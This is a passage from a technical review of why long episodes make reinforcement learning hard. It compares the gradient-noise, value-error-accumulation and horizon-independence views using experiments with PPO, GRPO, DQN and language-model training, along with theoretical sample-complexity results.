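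The critic columns assume λ = 0. When every move matters, even a perfect critic reduces the noise only by a factor of about the number of cells. The strongest signals come from cells near the end, which the agent rarely reaches.

The exponential growth is consistent with the linear bound on the noise scale, because Wei and colleagues derive that bound by assuming that the true gradient does not shrink as episodes get longer. In the all-or-nothing corridor, the gradient shrinks very fast. If s is the chance of success, the variance falls roughly in proportion to s, but the squared gradient falls in proportion to s², so their ratio grows as 1/s. Whether the growth is linear or exponential depends on whether success becomes rarer as episodes get longer.

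Two papers on training language models reach the same result, though their formulas look different. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared average gradient divided by the variance, and finds that it is proportional to the batch size times the probability of success. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the average gradient by the standard deviation. For n steps that each succeed with probability p, this ratio is proportional to p^(n/2) per attempt. Squaring it gives pⁿ, the probability of success.

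Batch size times success probability is the expected number of wins in a batch. In all-or-nothing tasks, the noise view is therefore close to the exploration view, since in both, learning is hard because wins are rare. On the exploration view, one win in the whole of training may be enough to start learning, whereas on the noise view, a policy-gradient method that discards its data needs wins in every batch. At PPO's 2.3% success rate on *DoorKey*, a batch of a dozen episodes would contain no win about three times out of four.

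### Chains of school mathematics problems

Motwani and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct. They chained school mathematics problems so that each answer became an input to the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. One version trained on chains of five from the start. Another used the same total compute but followed a *curriculum*, which began with single problems and moved up one length at a time. The table gives accuracy on unseen chains. Its second column gives the accuracy expected if the model made mistakes independently at its single-problem rate.

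| Problems in chain | Independent mistakes | Before training | Trained on chains of five | Trained with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 1.5% | 9.8% |

Success fell much faster with task length than it would have if mistakes were independent. The researchers attribute the difference to skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of intermediate values. If they are right, multiplying per-step success rates overestimates success on long tasks.

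Training directly on chains of five didn't improve accuracy on them, but the curriculum nearly tripled it. In the paper's simplified model of the task, the required batch size grows exponentially with chain length under direct training, but only linearly with a curriculum. The experiment is consistent with this, but it doesn't establish whether the curriculum helped by reducing noise or by improving exploration, because easier chains make wins more frequent, which helps with both.

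Fu and colleagues come closer to separating them. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on generated mathematics problems whose solutions take 8, 16 or 24 steps. One version rewarded only the final answer. Two others gave partial credit, using a second language model to judge how much of a reference solution each attempt had reached. One of these spread the total credit over the whole attempt, and the other credited each quarter with the progress made in it.

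At 8 steps, final-answer rewards did about as well as the other two methods, with 68% success compared with 76% for whole-attempt credit and 65% for credit by quarter. In the same order, the success rates were 8%, 33% and 42% at 16 steps, and 9%, 9% and 19% at 24 steps. The untrained model solved about 6% of problems at both 16 and 24 steps.

Partial credit gives the model extra information, so its lead over final-answer rewards is weak evidence about noise. The comparison between the two partial-credit versions is better evidence, because both use the same judge and reference solutions and differ mainly in how precisely they assign credit. More precise credit didn't help on short problems but doubled the success rate on the longest ones, as the noise view predicts.

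### Training language-model agents without a critic

Researchers now test these ideas mainly on language models because their episodes can be extremely long. Each token, or word fragment, counts as an action, so a single answer can take thousands of actions. Training on episodes this long is possible largely because a pretrained model already succeeds some of the time.

The most widely used critic-free method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every action in the attempt gets that same advantage. If all the attempts fail, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts at the 50-step task above,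 this would happen about 96% of the time.

Li and colleagues keep the group but improve the baseline. They observed that training often goes well for hundreds of steps, then collapses after a sudden jump in gradient size. Their *optimal token baseline* is a weighted average of the group's rewards, recalculated at every token. Attempts with a larger sum of squared score terms up to that token get more weight, because they can disturb the update most.

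Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, so the plain average is 0.25. If the successful attempt has three times the weight of each other attempt at some token, the baseline there rises to 0.5. The successful attempt's advantage then falls from 0.75 to 0.5, which shrinks the largest term in the update.

Calculating the true size of every score term would take too much computation. Li and colleagues instead use 1 − 2π(y) + Σπ², where π(y) is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over the squared probabilities of all tokens, which the model calculates anyway. This is zero if the chosen token had a probability of 1. For a very unlikely token, it is about 1 if the probabilities were spread over many alternatives, and close to 2 if one other token had nearly all the probability.

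They tested the method on mathematics with Qwen3-8B-Base, which answered directly, and Qwen2.5-7B, which could run Python code over up to five turns. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, the new baseline scored 37.3% to GRPO's 31.4% for direct answers, and 41.5% to 27.6% with Python. These are the best scores each method reached at any point, so GRPO's later collapse doesn't explain the gap. Groups of four attempts did about as well as groups of 32, and used 66% fewer tokens for direct answers and 68% fewer with Python.

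The experiments are stronger than the theory behind them. Li and colleagues get a usable formula by assuming that score terms from different tokens tend to point in similar directions, but the derivation of the linear bound shows that these terms are uncorrelated on average. The baseline is therefore a well-motivated approximation of the optimum.

Jiang and colleagues try to assign credit to individual actions. They report that GRPO becomes unstable as interactions get longer, while PPO stays stable but learns more slowly because its critic needs time to become useful. Their alternative, Hindsight Policy Optimization, converts each situation and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so two wordings of the same search query end up close together. It then compares steps from successful episodes with steps the current policy takes, gives each step an advantage based on this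 comparison, and combines that with the usual advantage for the whole episode. Because the method pools similar actions, it doesn't need exactly the same sentence to succeed repeatedly. They report that this substantially reduced training noise on several long tasks.

Zheng and colleagues use an *evolution strategy*, which has no score terms. It adds random noise to the model's weights once, plays whole episodes with the altered model, and moves the weights towards the variants that earned more reward. Its estimate therefore contains no sum over actions. On Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5 or 10 moves, it was roughly level with PPO and GRPO. At 15 moves it was 12.5 percentage points ahead of the best GRPO version. The noise view predicts this pattern, but the lead amounts to only four of the 32 test puzzles.

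### When a critic pays off

Wei and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs. They gave PPO and GRPO the same training objective, so the two differed in how they estimated advantages, and they varied the number of episodes per batch from 4 to 65,536.

Two of the tasks were Pendulum and HalfCheetah (a simulated runner), with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 steps and a single reward at the end. In the other two, Qwen2.5-3B solved mathematics problems and Qwen3.5-4B worked on a computer's command line for up to 64 turns.

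They also varied how much PPO relied on its critic by setting λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where a larger α means less reliance. At the first step of a long episode, the actual final reward gets a weight of only 0.00005 when α = 0.1, but 0.51 when α = 1.5. The table shows the smallest batch size at which GRPO matched or beat PPO and continued to do so at every larger size tested.

| Task | Against PPO with heavy reliance (α = 0.1) | Against PPO with light reliance (α = 1.5) |
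|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | leads from 4 | leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | leads from 256 | leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | leads from 65,536 | ties at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | leads from 16 | leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | leads from 4,096 | PPO always ahead at the largest size |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | ties from 256 | PPO always ahead at the largest size |
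| Mathematics | leads from 1,024 | ties from 256 |
| Command line | not tested | ties at 2,048 |

Longer episodes generally made the critic worth having at larger batch sizes. Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with two quantities. One is the noise scale, written ν. The other is the *alignment* c, which measures how closely the average estimate points along the true gradient, with 1 meaning exactly. For a batch of B episodes, the expected match between the update and the true gradient is about

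c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches reduce the effect of ν but can't raise the match above c. A critic usually lowers both ν and c, so it helps when the batch size B is small and can hurt when B is large.

In HalfCheetah at 200 steps, GRPO's noise scale was about 4,032. If GRPO's alignment is 1, the formula predicts a match of 0.125 for a batch of 64 episodes and about 0.71 for a batch of 4,096. Direct measurements supported the formula, with a typical error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

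In the same measurements, GRPO's noise scale also grew with length. When length increased 40-fold, from 5 to 200 steps, the noise scale rose about 41-fold in Pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold in HalfCheetah (from 144 to 4,032). That is close to linear over the whole range, but most of the relative increase came between 5 and 25 steps. Three lengths and few training runs are too little data to say much more about the shape of the curve.

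There was no sign of exponential growth, and no reason to expect it. The final reward reflected the agent's average performance over the episode, so one mistake didn't ruin it, and the squared gradient grew with episode length instead of shrinking.

In the command-line experiments, GRPO's average test score with 128 episodes per batch was 29.1%, compared with 33.8% for the better version of PPO. With 512 episodes, the scores were 32.9% and 38.8%, and with 2,048 all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other. PPO at 128 episodes used an estimated 91 GPU-hours to match a score that took GRPO 342. Pretraining PPO's critic added about 50 GPU-hours, but PPO still used less compute in total. At the largest batch size, GRPO needed 18–29% less compute than PPO for the same result. Each method had only one training run per batch size, so the smaller differences may be chance.

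### What this means for PPO and A2C in games

These results apply to A2C as well as PPO, because Wei and colleagues made only one update per batch of fresh data in Pendulum and HalfCheetah. Under that condition the two algorithms have the same gradient, as the earlier CartPole comparison showed. They still differ in how much each relies on its critic.

PPO's common setting of λ = 0.95 equals the heavy-reliance version at 200 steps. For 1,000-step episodes it would correspond to α = 0.02, which means relying on the critic more heavily than any version in the experiment. A2C, which uses five-step stretches of play, relies on it even more. Both algorithms therefore keep noise low in long games, A2C especially, but depend on a critic that may be wrong.

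For typical game-playing batches, this looks like a sensible trade. PPO's 1,024 steps contain about five 200-step episodes, and with so few episodes a critic nearly always helped. Removing it, as GRPO does, makes sense when an experimenter can collect hundreds or thousands of episodes per update. Someone who keeps the critic in a long game has reason to try a higher λ, which reduces reliance on the critic. In the 200-step HalfCheetah task, PPO with light reliance on the critic stayed ahead of GRPO even at 65,536 episodes, while PPO with λ = 0.95 only tied with GRPO.

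However, a critic can't help before the first win because it has no reward to predict. Wei and colleagues pretrained the critics for their language models, but the critics in most game experiments with PPO and A2C aren't pretrained.

DQN's updates contain no score terms, and each target depends on one observed step. If noisy policy gradients were the main reason that long games are hard, DQN should do better relative to PPO and A2C as games get longer, provided that random play wins equally often at every length and DQN's value estimates stay accurate.

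## The view that errors build up in learned values

DQN's updates avoid the noise that comes from crediting one reward to hundreds of actions, but almost every update relies on the network's own estimate of the next state's value. On a third view, this reliance makes long games hard. Information about a reward spreads slowly back to earlier states, and small errors in the estimates add up along the way. Enough training can overcome the slowness, but the errors may remain however long training lasts.

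### How fast a reward spreads backwards

In the ten-cell corridor, DQN's estimate for the first cell did not reflect the reward until the ninth refresh of the target network. This delay becomes serious in longer games. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, the only reward comes at the end, and DQN refreshes its target network every 1,000 steps of play. Reward information moves back one state per refresh, so it takes about 100,000 steps of play to reach the start. Mnih and colleagues refreshed the network every 40,000 frames in 2016, and at that rate it would take about 4 million frames.

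The usual remedy is an *n-step return*, which adds up the next n observed rewards before it falls back on the network's estimate:

y = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₜ₊ₙ,a′)

With n-step returns, reward information moves back n states per refresh. If n = 10, the 100-step chain needs about 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. A2C's five-step stretches work similarly, and Rainbow, the 2018 extension of DQN, uses three-step returns.

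The order of updates also matters. DQN draws stored steps at random, so early in training many of its updates move one estimate towards another that does not yet reflect any reward. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compared random ordering with training short-range estimates before the long-range ones that depend on them, using a small artificial environment with horizons from 256 to 2,048 steps. Training the short-range estimates first reduced the long-range error, and the benefit grew with the horizon.

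### How small errors add up

The second problem follows from a short calculation by Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*. Take a chain of H steps with no discounting, no randomness and a fixed policy. Write Qₜ for the estimate at step t, and define two errors:

- the *one-step error* eₜ = Qₜ − (rₜ + Qₜ₊₁), which is the gap between an estimate and its own training target
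- the *value error* εₜ, which is the gap between the estimate and the true value

True values satisfy the one-step rule exactly, so eₜ = εₜ − εₜ₊₁. At the end of the chain there is nothing left to predict and the value error is zero. Working backwards from there gives

εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1}

The value error therefore equals the sum of all the later one-step errors. Training minimizes the squares of the individual errors, so the training error can be very small even when their sum is large.

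If every one-step error in a 100-step chain is 0.01 and all have the same sign, the first estimate is off by 1, the corridor's whole reward. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the first estimate is typically off by 0.1. Xu and colleagues assume random errors, so their total error grows with the square root of the horizon. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) gives the worst case, in which the error grows in proportion to the number of estimates chained together.

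DQN computes its targets from the highest estimated action value in the next state, which tends to make the errors positive. Suppose both actions in a state are truly worth 0, and each estimate is off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +0.1 three times out of four, so the average target is 0.05 too high. Over 100 such steps, the overestimate could reach about 5. Double DQN reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another.

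### The combination lock

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether this happens in practice. Their combination lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the first state. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, with no discounting, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left.

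The agents learned from fixed data that covered every state and action evenly, so exploration could not be the obstacle, though random play would almost never open a long lock. The updates also had no policy-gradient noise. Park and colleagues compared one-step DQN with 64-step DQN, both with the double-DQN correction, over 5 million updates. In the longest lock, one-step DQN chains together about 4,096 estimates, compared with only 64 for 64-step DQN.

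As the lock got longer, one-step DQN's success rate fell faster than the other version's. The two versions had similar training errors, but one-step DQN's Q-values were much further from the true values, and their error grew with distance from the goal.

The value estimates are least accurate in the first state, where the agent needs the most accuracy. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start, which adds 4,000 steps from the 4,000th state but only one from the first. In the first state, the agent must therefore detect a difference of 1 between two values of around −4,000. If it gets that comparison wrong and always takes the action with the higher Q-value, it never leaves the first state.

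The slow spread of information about the goal probably doesn't explain the result. The target network moved 0.5% of the way towards the trained network at each update, a lag of roughly 200 updates per state. At that rate, the information would take around 800,000 updates to cross the longest lock, well within the 5 million. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues concede that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed, but their 64-step version did far better with the default network.

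The experiment may have favored 64-step DQN because half of its training stretches consisted of 64 wrong actions in a row. These wasted 64 steps, not one, so its targets for wrong actions were too low and the correct action was easier to identify. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment without this advantage, using stretches that began with either action and continued with correct ones. One-step learning's error still grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states, and 64-step learning avoided this growth.

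Adding up one-step errors cannot by itself explain a thousandfold increase. If those errors had stayed the same size, making the lock eight times longer would have increased their sum at most eightfold. The individual errors must have grown too, perhaps because Xu and colleagues trained for only a million updates.

The lock gives a reward at every step, so by a simple count its rewards are dense. On this view, the main difficulty is the number of estimates between a decision and its consequences, and rare rewards matter less.

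### The price of longer returns

An n-step return reflects everything the agent did in those n steps, including its mistakes. If a blunder follows a good move within those steps, it lowers the target for the good move. One-step targets don't have this problem because they are calculated as if the agent will take the best next action.

Xu and colleagues measured the cost by replacing some correct actions in the lock's data with wrong ones. Even when 88% of the 64-step stretches contained no mistake, 64-step learning broke down. One-step learning was unaffected by the mistakes, but still had its large errors in long locks. Their formula for the squared error at the start of a task shows both effects:

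error² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

Here L is the average squared one-step or n-step training error, and A is how much worse the stored actions are, on average, than the ones the learned policy would take. A larger n reduces the first term and increases the second.

Online DQN has the same trade-off because its replay buffer contains random exploration and the choices of older, worse policies. If the agent explores on 10% of its steps, the chance that a return contains no exploratory action after the first step is 39% for a ten-step return and about 1 in 760 for a 64-step return. This is a good reason for DQN variants to keep n small, although some random actions do no harm. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) adds that a fixed n can obscure important decisions within the n steps.

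Two methods from 2026 try to get the benefit without the drawback. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps one-step targets but penalizes estimates that contradict longer stretches of experience. For example, the best return from a state must be at least the reward the agent collected over some stretch from that state, plus the best return from where it ended up. In a random environment this holds only on average, so the penalty introduces its own bias.

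Xu and colleagues choose the length separately for each target. Their method extends a target through a stored action only if the network rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. On six simulated robot domains, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 49% for eight-step returns, the best fixed length they tried. Using the same 16-step stretches without this check gave the worst average result.

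However, 77% of the method's targets were ordinary one-step targets, and none extended beyond six steps. The average target was about 1.3 steps long, which makes the chain of estimates only a quarter shorter. This should reduce the accumulated error only slightly, so something else must explain much of the gain on these tasks.

### A billion transitions of robot data

Park and colleagues also asked whether more data would let agents solve long tasks. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes. In two others, it had to solve button puzzles in which each press also switches neighboring buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. The data came from scripted robots doing random things, such as moving a cube or pressing a button. The agents then had to reach assigned goals, with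 no reward for partial progress.

The standard methods worked well with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the scripts evidently produced useful data. The same methods didn't master any of the four harder tasks. Adding cubes lengthens the task, but it also multiplies the possible arrangements, so this contrast alone can't show that length was the problem. Comparing methods on the same task is more informative.

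One comparison changed only the value learning in SAC+BC, a standard method that learns one-step values and a separate policy. It replaced the one-step values with n-step returns, with n set to 25 or 50. Another comparison used no learned values. An imitation learner copied the data either directly or with a *two-level policy*, in which the upper level picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and the lower level picks the movements to reach it.

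Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, combines both ideas. An upper-level policy proposes 32 subgoals of the kind that appear in the data, a value function trained on n-step returns picks the best one, and a lower-level policy imitates the movements that lead to it. Double SHARSA also samples 32 movements and picks the best. The table gives success rates with 100 million steps of data.

| Task | One-step values | n-step values | Imitation | Two-level imitation | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
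|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 36% | 22% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 71% | 0% | 6% | 96% | 94% |
| 24-button puzzle | 14% | 21% | 0% | 4% | 64% | 72% |
| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 6% | 27% | 53% | 68% |

Longer returns helped a great deal in the maze and the smaller puzzle, as this view predicts. Contrastive RL, which doesn't bootstrap, also beat one-step values in the maze, with 76%. But n-step returns did not help in the cube task, where only methods with a two-level policy ever succeeded.

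Park and colleagues attribute this to a separate problem in the policy. Even with perfect values, the network has to learn which small movement suits a goal hundreds of steps away. That relationship can be very complicated, but a nearby subgoal makes it simpler.

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) give a more specific explanation in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. Goal-conditioned agents learn by treating a later state in the data as if it had been the goal. A distant goal often provides little information about the current action. For example, three cubes can reach the same final arrangement in up to six orders, so the agent can't tell from that arrangement which cube to pick up first. A policy that trains mostly on such goals learns to rely less on goals in general.

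To test this, Zhou and colleagues had a perfect planner supply nearby subgoals, so the trained policies never had to handle a distant one. Imitation policies trained on distant goals still did much worse than those trained on near ones. Imitation uses no learned values, so accumulated value errors can't have caused this gap. The gap was smaller for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a long-range policy to respond to changes in its surroundings the way a short-range policy does. This raised the success rate from 4% to 30% with three cubes and from 40% to 57% with two. An agent that plays a game with one fixed objective doesn't have this problem, so the cube results are less relevant to DQN than the maze and puzzle results.

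Ten times more data didn't close the gaps. With a billion steps, the one-step method stayed at 0% on the cubes and 16% on each puzzle, while SHARSA fell from 36% to 21% on the cubes. Park and colleagues also tried nine changes to the one-step method, including networks of up to 591 million parameters, Transformers, larger batches and five times more training. None worked as well across the four tasks as shortening the horizon, although longer training, larger batches and a penalty on large weights each helped in the maze.

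No method mastered all four tasks. In the 24-button puzzle, every method failed on the same one of the five test goals at every amount of data. Using two levels shortens the chain of estimates by a fixed factor, so the errors will probably return in longer tasks. Park and colleagues leave open how to handle horizons of any length.

### From fixed data to online DQN

All of these experiments by Park and colleagues use *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Ordinary DQN learns online, from data it collects as it plays.

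The basic mechanism carries over to online training, since the combination lock used DQN's own update rule and the identity between value error and summed one-step errors holds wherever the data came from. The effect may be smaller online, because an agent that overrates a move will try it, get a worse result than it predicted and train on that result, whereas an offline agent can overrate the same move forever. Online correction is still incomplete, because the agent rarely tries moves it underrates and each correction has to spread backwards one step at a time.

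Xu and colleagues provide some evidence from online learning. They trained robot agents for a million updates on fixed data, then for a million steps of the agents' own play. Average success rose during online play from 40% to 74% with their method and from 34% to 62% with *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*. In a giant maze for a four-legged robot, the success rate of one method with ordinary one-step values rose from 1% after offline training to 28% after online play. With Xu and colleagues' targets, it rose from 0% to 90%.

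Online play helped every method, but the choice of target still mattered. These agents still started from a large dataset and controlled robots with continuous movements. The results make error accumulation a credible problem for online DQN in long games, but they don't show how long a game has to be before it matters.

### Discounting and its price

A discount factor γ below 1 limits how far errors can build up. An error k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, so one-step errors of at most e can add up to no more than e/(1 − γ), however long the game is. The term 1/(1 − γ) is called the *discount horizon*, and is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still carry much weight.

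| Discount factor | Discount horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 500 steps away | Most that one-step errors of 0.01 can add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.003% | about 10⁻²¹% | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.7% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 61% | 10 |

n-step returns tighten this limit too. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that when each decision covers a block of h actions, the accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead. At γ = 0.99 and h = 10, that is about 10 instead of 100.

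The drawback of discounting is that distant rewards almost disappear. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away has a discounted value of about 0.007. If a bad move only wastes one step, it lowers that value by about 0.00007, and DQN's value estimates must reflect this difference for it to choose correctly.

Discounting usually does more harm than good when the only reward is distant. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives after 500 steps, and each step adds an error of 0.01 with the same sign. Without discounting, the accumulated error is 5, or five times the reward. Setting γ to 0.99 cuts the error to about 1, but it also cuts the reward's value to 0.007, so the error is now about 150 times the discounted reward. One-step errors may also shrink when values do, which would make this ratio smaller. Discounting helps more when nearby rewards are a good guide to what to do.

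Discounting can also change which choice looks best. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork where one path yields a reward of 10 at once and the other yields 0, then 50, then −50. The first path has the higher total, 10 against 0, but at γ = 0.5 the second is worth 12.5, so a very accurate learner with that discount factor would reliably take the wrong path.

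Samiei and colleagues tested how the best discount factor depends on where the rewards are. Their agent moved around a grid collecting 40 items in two clusters, with up to 5,000 steps per episode. They tried ten discount factors, with discount horizons from 2 steps to infinity. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the clusters were tight and about 32 when the items were more spread out. It also grew longer when the number of items per cluster was reduced from 20 to 2, especially when the items were scattered.

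Other tasks on the grid had different best discount horizons. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well when the agent had to reach one large prize while avoiding lava. A horizon of 128 steps was best when a prize disappeared after a time limit and smaller rewards remained. The best horizon thus depended on the distance between worthwhile rewards, and could be a tiny fraction of the episode's maximum length.

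These agents stored a separate value for each state-action pair instead of using a neural network. The results therefore show that reward layout matters even without the errors that networks introduce, but the exact numbers are unlikely to hold for DQN.

Samiei and colleagues also had an agent combine Q-values from several discount factors and learn how much weight to give each. It scored about as well as the best single discount factor across three tasks in a row. On the third task, though, it gave more weight to poorer discount factors in five of the ten seeds.

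### Learning features from shorter horizons

In *Short-to-Long*, Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) use low discount factors for a different purpose, and their experiments include online learning from scratch. They point out that when a network's estimate 32 steps ahead changes during training, the effect on the current target is about 21 times weaker at γ = 0.9 than at 0.99. Low discount factors therefore give steadier targets, but an agent that acted on values learned this way would be short-sighted.

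Their solution is to train four networks side by side, with discount horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its internal features to the next, and only the last, with γ = 0.99, chooses actions. Its training can't alter the other three networks, which keep learning from their own steadier targets.

The method beat a scaled-up version of PQN, a recent relative of DQN, on 40 of 57 Atari games. The median gain was modest, at about 5% of the gap between random and human play. A single wider network with as many parameters did clearly worse, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. Giving all four networks a discount factor of 0.99 removed a little under half of the average gain by the end of training.

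On simulated robots, the method did better in 465 of 720 paired comparisons after a million steps, although on average it was behind during the first half of training. Che and colleagues suggest that the shorter-horizon features need time to develop before they become useful.

This is evidence that long-horizon targets make online learning harder, which is part of the error view. But Che and colleagues measured how much the targets shifted, not how far the Q-values were from the true ones, so the experiment doesn't show that errors accumulated over the length of a game.

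### DQN should lose ground in longer games

A2C and PPO also bootstrap, but over more steps at a time. In a 200-step episode, one-step DQN chains about 200 estimates. A2C bootstraps over at most five steps, so it chains at least 40. PPO with λ = 0.95 bootstraps over about 20 steps on average, so it chains around ten. Both train their critics on fresh data from the current policy and don't take a maximum over actions, so they don't share DQN's tendency to overestimate.

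Errors also harm DQN more, because a small error can change which action it chooses when the actions have similar estimated values. In PPO and A2C, a poor critic makes the updates less accurate, but observed rewards still contribute to each advantage.

The error view therefore implies that one-step DQN will fall behind PPO as games get longer, while the noise view implies the opposite. Both effects could occur and partly cancel, so comparing final scores may not separate them. Comparing DQN's predicted values with the returns it actually gets would be more informative. If errors are accumulating, the gap should be widest early in the episode, and a moderate n-step return should narrow it and improve play.

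## The view that length alone does not make a game hard

A fourth view is that length matters little if the game's other properties stay the same. Rare wins, noisy gradients and accumulated errors all tend to get worse as games get longer, but this doesn't show that length is the cause. In a longer corridor, for example, the agent also has more states to learn about, and random play wins less often. Part of the support for this view is mathematical and concerns the best that any algorithm could do. The rest comes mainly from a study of 155 games and what distinguishes the ones PPO and DQN can solve.

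### How many episodes the best algorithm needs

In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal posed as an open problem whether longer games must take more episodes to learn. They counted episodes rather than steps because a longer episode supplies more steps of data. They also scaled rewards so that the total in an episode lies between 0 and 1. Without this scaling, a 1,000-step game could have a maximum return of 1,000, and getting within 0.1 of the best return would be a far stricter target than in a one-step game. They conjectured that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to the game's length.

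Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved the conjecture wrong. For a game with S states, A actions and a horizon of T, their algorithm gets within ε of the best possible return after roughly

S⁵A⁴ (log T)³ / ε³

episodes, leaving out smaller factors. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles log T, so the number of episodes rises about eightfold instead of a hundredfold. The result covers sparse rewards too. Much earlier work assumed that no single step pays more than 1/T, but Wang and colleagues limit only the total, so a game may pay its whole reward on the last step.

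The proof starts with a finite list of policies. Rounding every probability and reward in a game to a fine grid leaves only a finite number of possible games, and the list contains a best policy for each. Any real game closely resembles one of these rounded games, so that rounded game's best policy is nearly the best in the real one. The list is enormous, but the logarithm of its size grows only with log T.

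The algorithm then has to evaluate the whole list without playing every policy. For each state and action, it records the outcomes it observes, in order. To test a new policy, it simulates an episode by taking the next unused outcome from the relevant record at every step. These outcomes came from the real game, so the simulated episode is as good as a real one unless a record runs out. The algorithm plays a real episode only when it estimates that a record is likely to run out. In that case, the new policy visits some state-action pair more often than earlier policies did, so playing it adds outcomes that the records lack. This can happen only a limited number of times, and the data needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

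A year later, *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) removed the horizon from the bound altogether. Part of the logarithm had come from the grid, which must be finer for longer games. The new analysis relies on *stationary* policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A game with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 of these, however long it lasts. The best policy may also depend on how much time is left, so the proof has to relate the two kinds of policy. The drawback is that the number of episodes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

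The most recent result is by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. They bound the *regret*, which is the total return an agent loses over K episodes by not playing the best policy from the start. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most

√(SAK) + S⁸A³

The first term is the same as for a task with only one decision per episode, so after enough episodes the guarantee for a long game is as good as for a one-step game. But that may take a great many episodes. With only 10 states and 2 actions, the second term is already 800 million. An agent can lose at most 1 per episode, so the guarantee is uninformative until the agent has played at least 800 million episodes. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the proof guarantees.

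All three results assume that the game's rules stay the same from step to step. If the rules could change at every step, an agent would have more to learn in a longer game. Zhou and colleagues note that some dependence on the horizon is then unavoidable in general.

### Why the theorems don't describe PPO or DQN

A corridor of N cells has about 2N states, so under these theorems it can get harder as it gets longer. But the number of episodes needed grows as a power of N under the 2020 bound, while random play needs about 2ᴺ episodes. As in Deep Sea, the exponential growth comes from random exploration, which PPO and DQN use.

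The algorithms in the proofs instead identify the states and actions they have little data on and seek them out. They also keep a separate record for every state and action, which is why theorists call such problems *tabular*. PPO and DQN use neural networks because most games have too many states for that. Even a short excerpt from an Atari game can have ten million states, which would make S⁵ equal to 10³⁵. The 2020 algorithm is also computationally inefficient, according to Zhou and colleagues, because it has to work through a very large list of policies.

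The theorems show that length alone doesn't make learning slow, but they don't explain why PPO and DQN, which lack these advantages, still solve many long games.

### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, took up that question. They considered deterministic games, where an action in a given state always has the same result. With A actions and T steps, there are Aᵀ possible action sequences. In the worst case, every sequence leads somewhere different and only one earns a reward. Any algorithm must then try about half of them to have an even chance of finding it, which takes about T × Aᵀ/2 steps. (This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because such a game also has around Aᵀ states.)

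Most games are much easier than this, and Laidlaw and colleagues noticed a possible reason. In about two-thirds of the games they studied, an agent can play optimally by learning the Q-values of random play and always taking the action with the highest one. Although random play is a poor strategy, its Q-values are often enough to identify the better move.

They turned this into an algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It settles one move at a time:

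1. From the current position, list every sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that start with the moves already settled, continue with the sequence, and finish with random moves.
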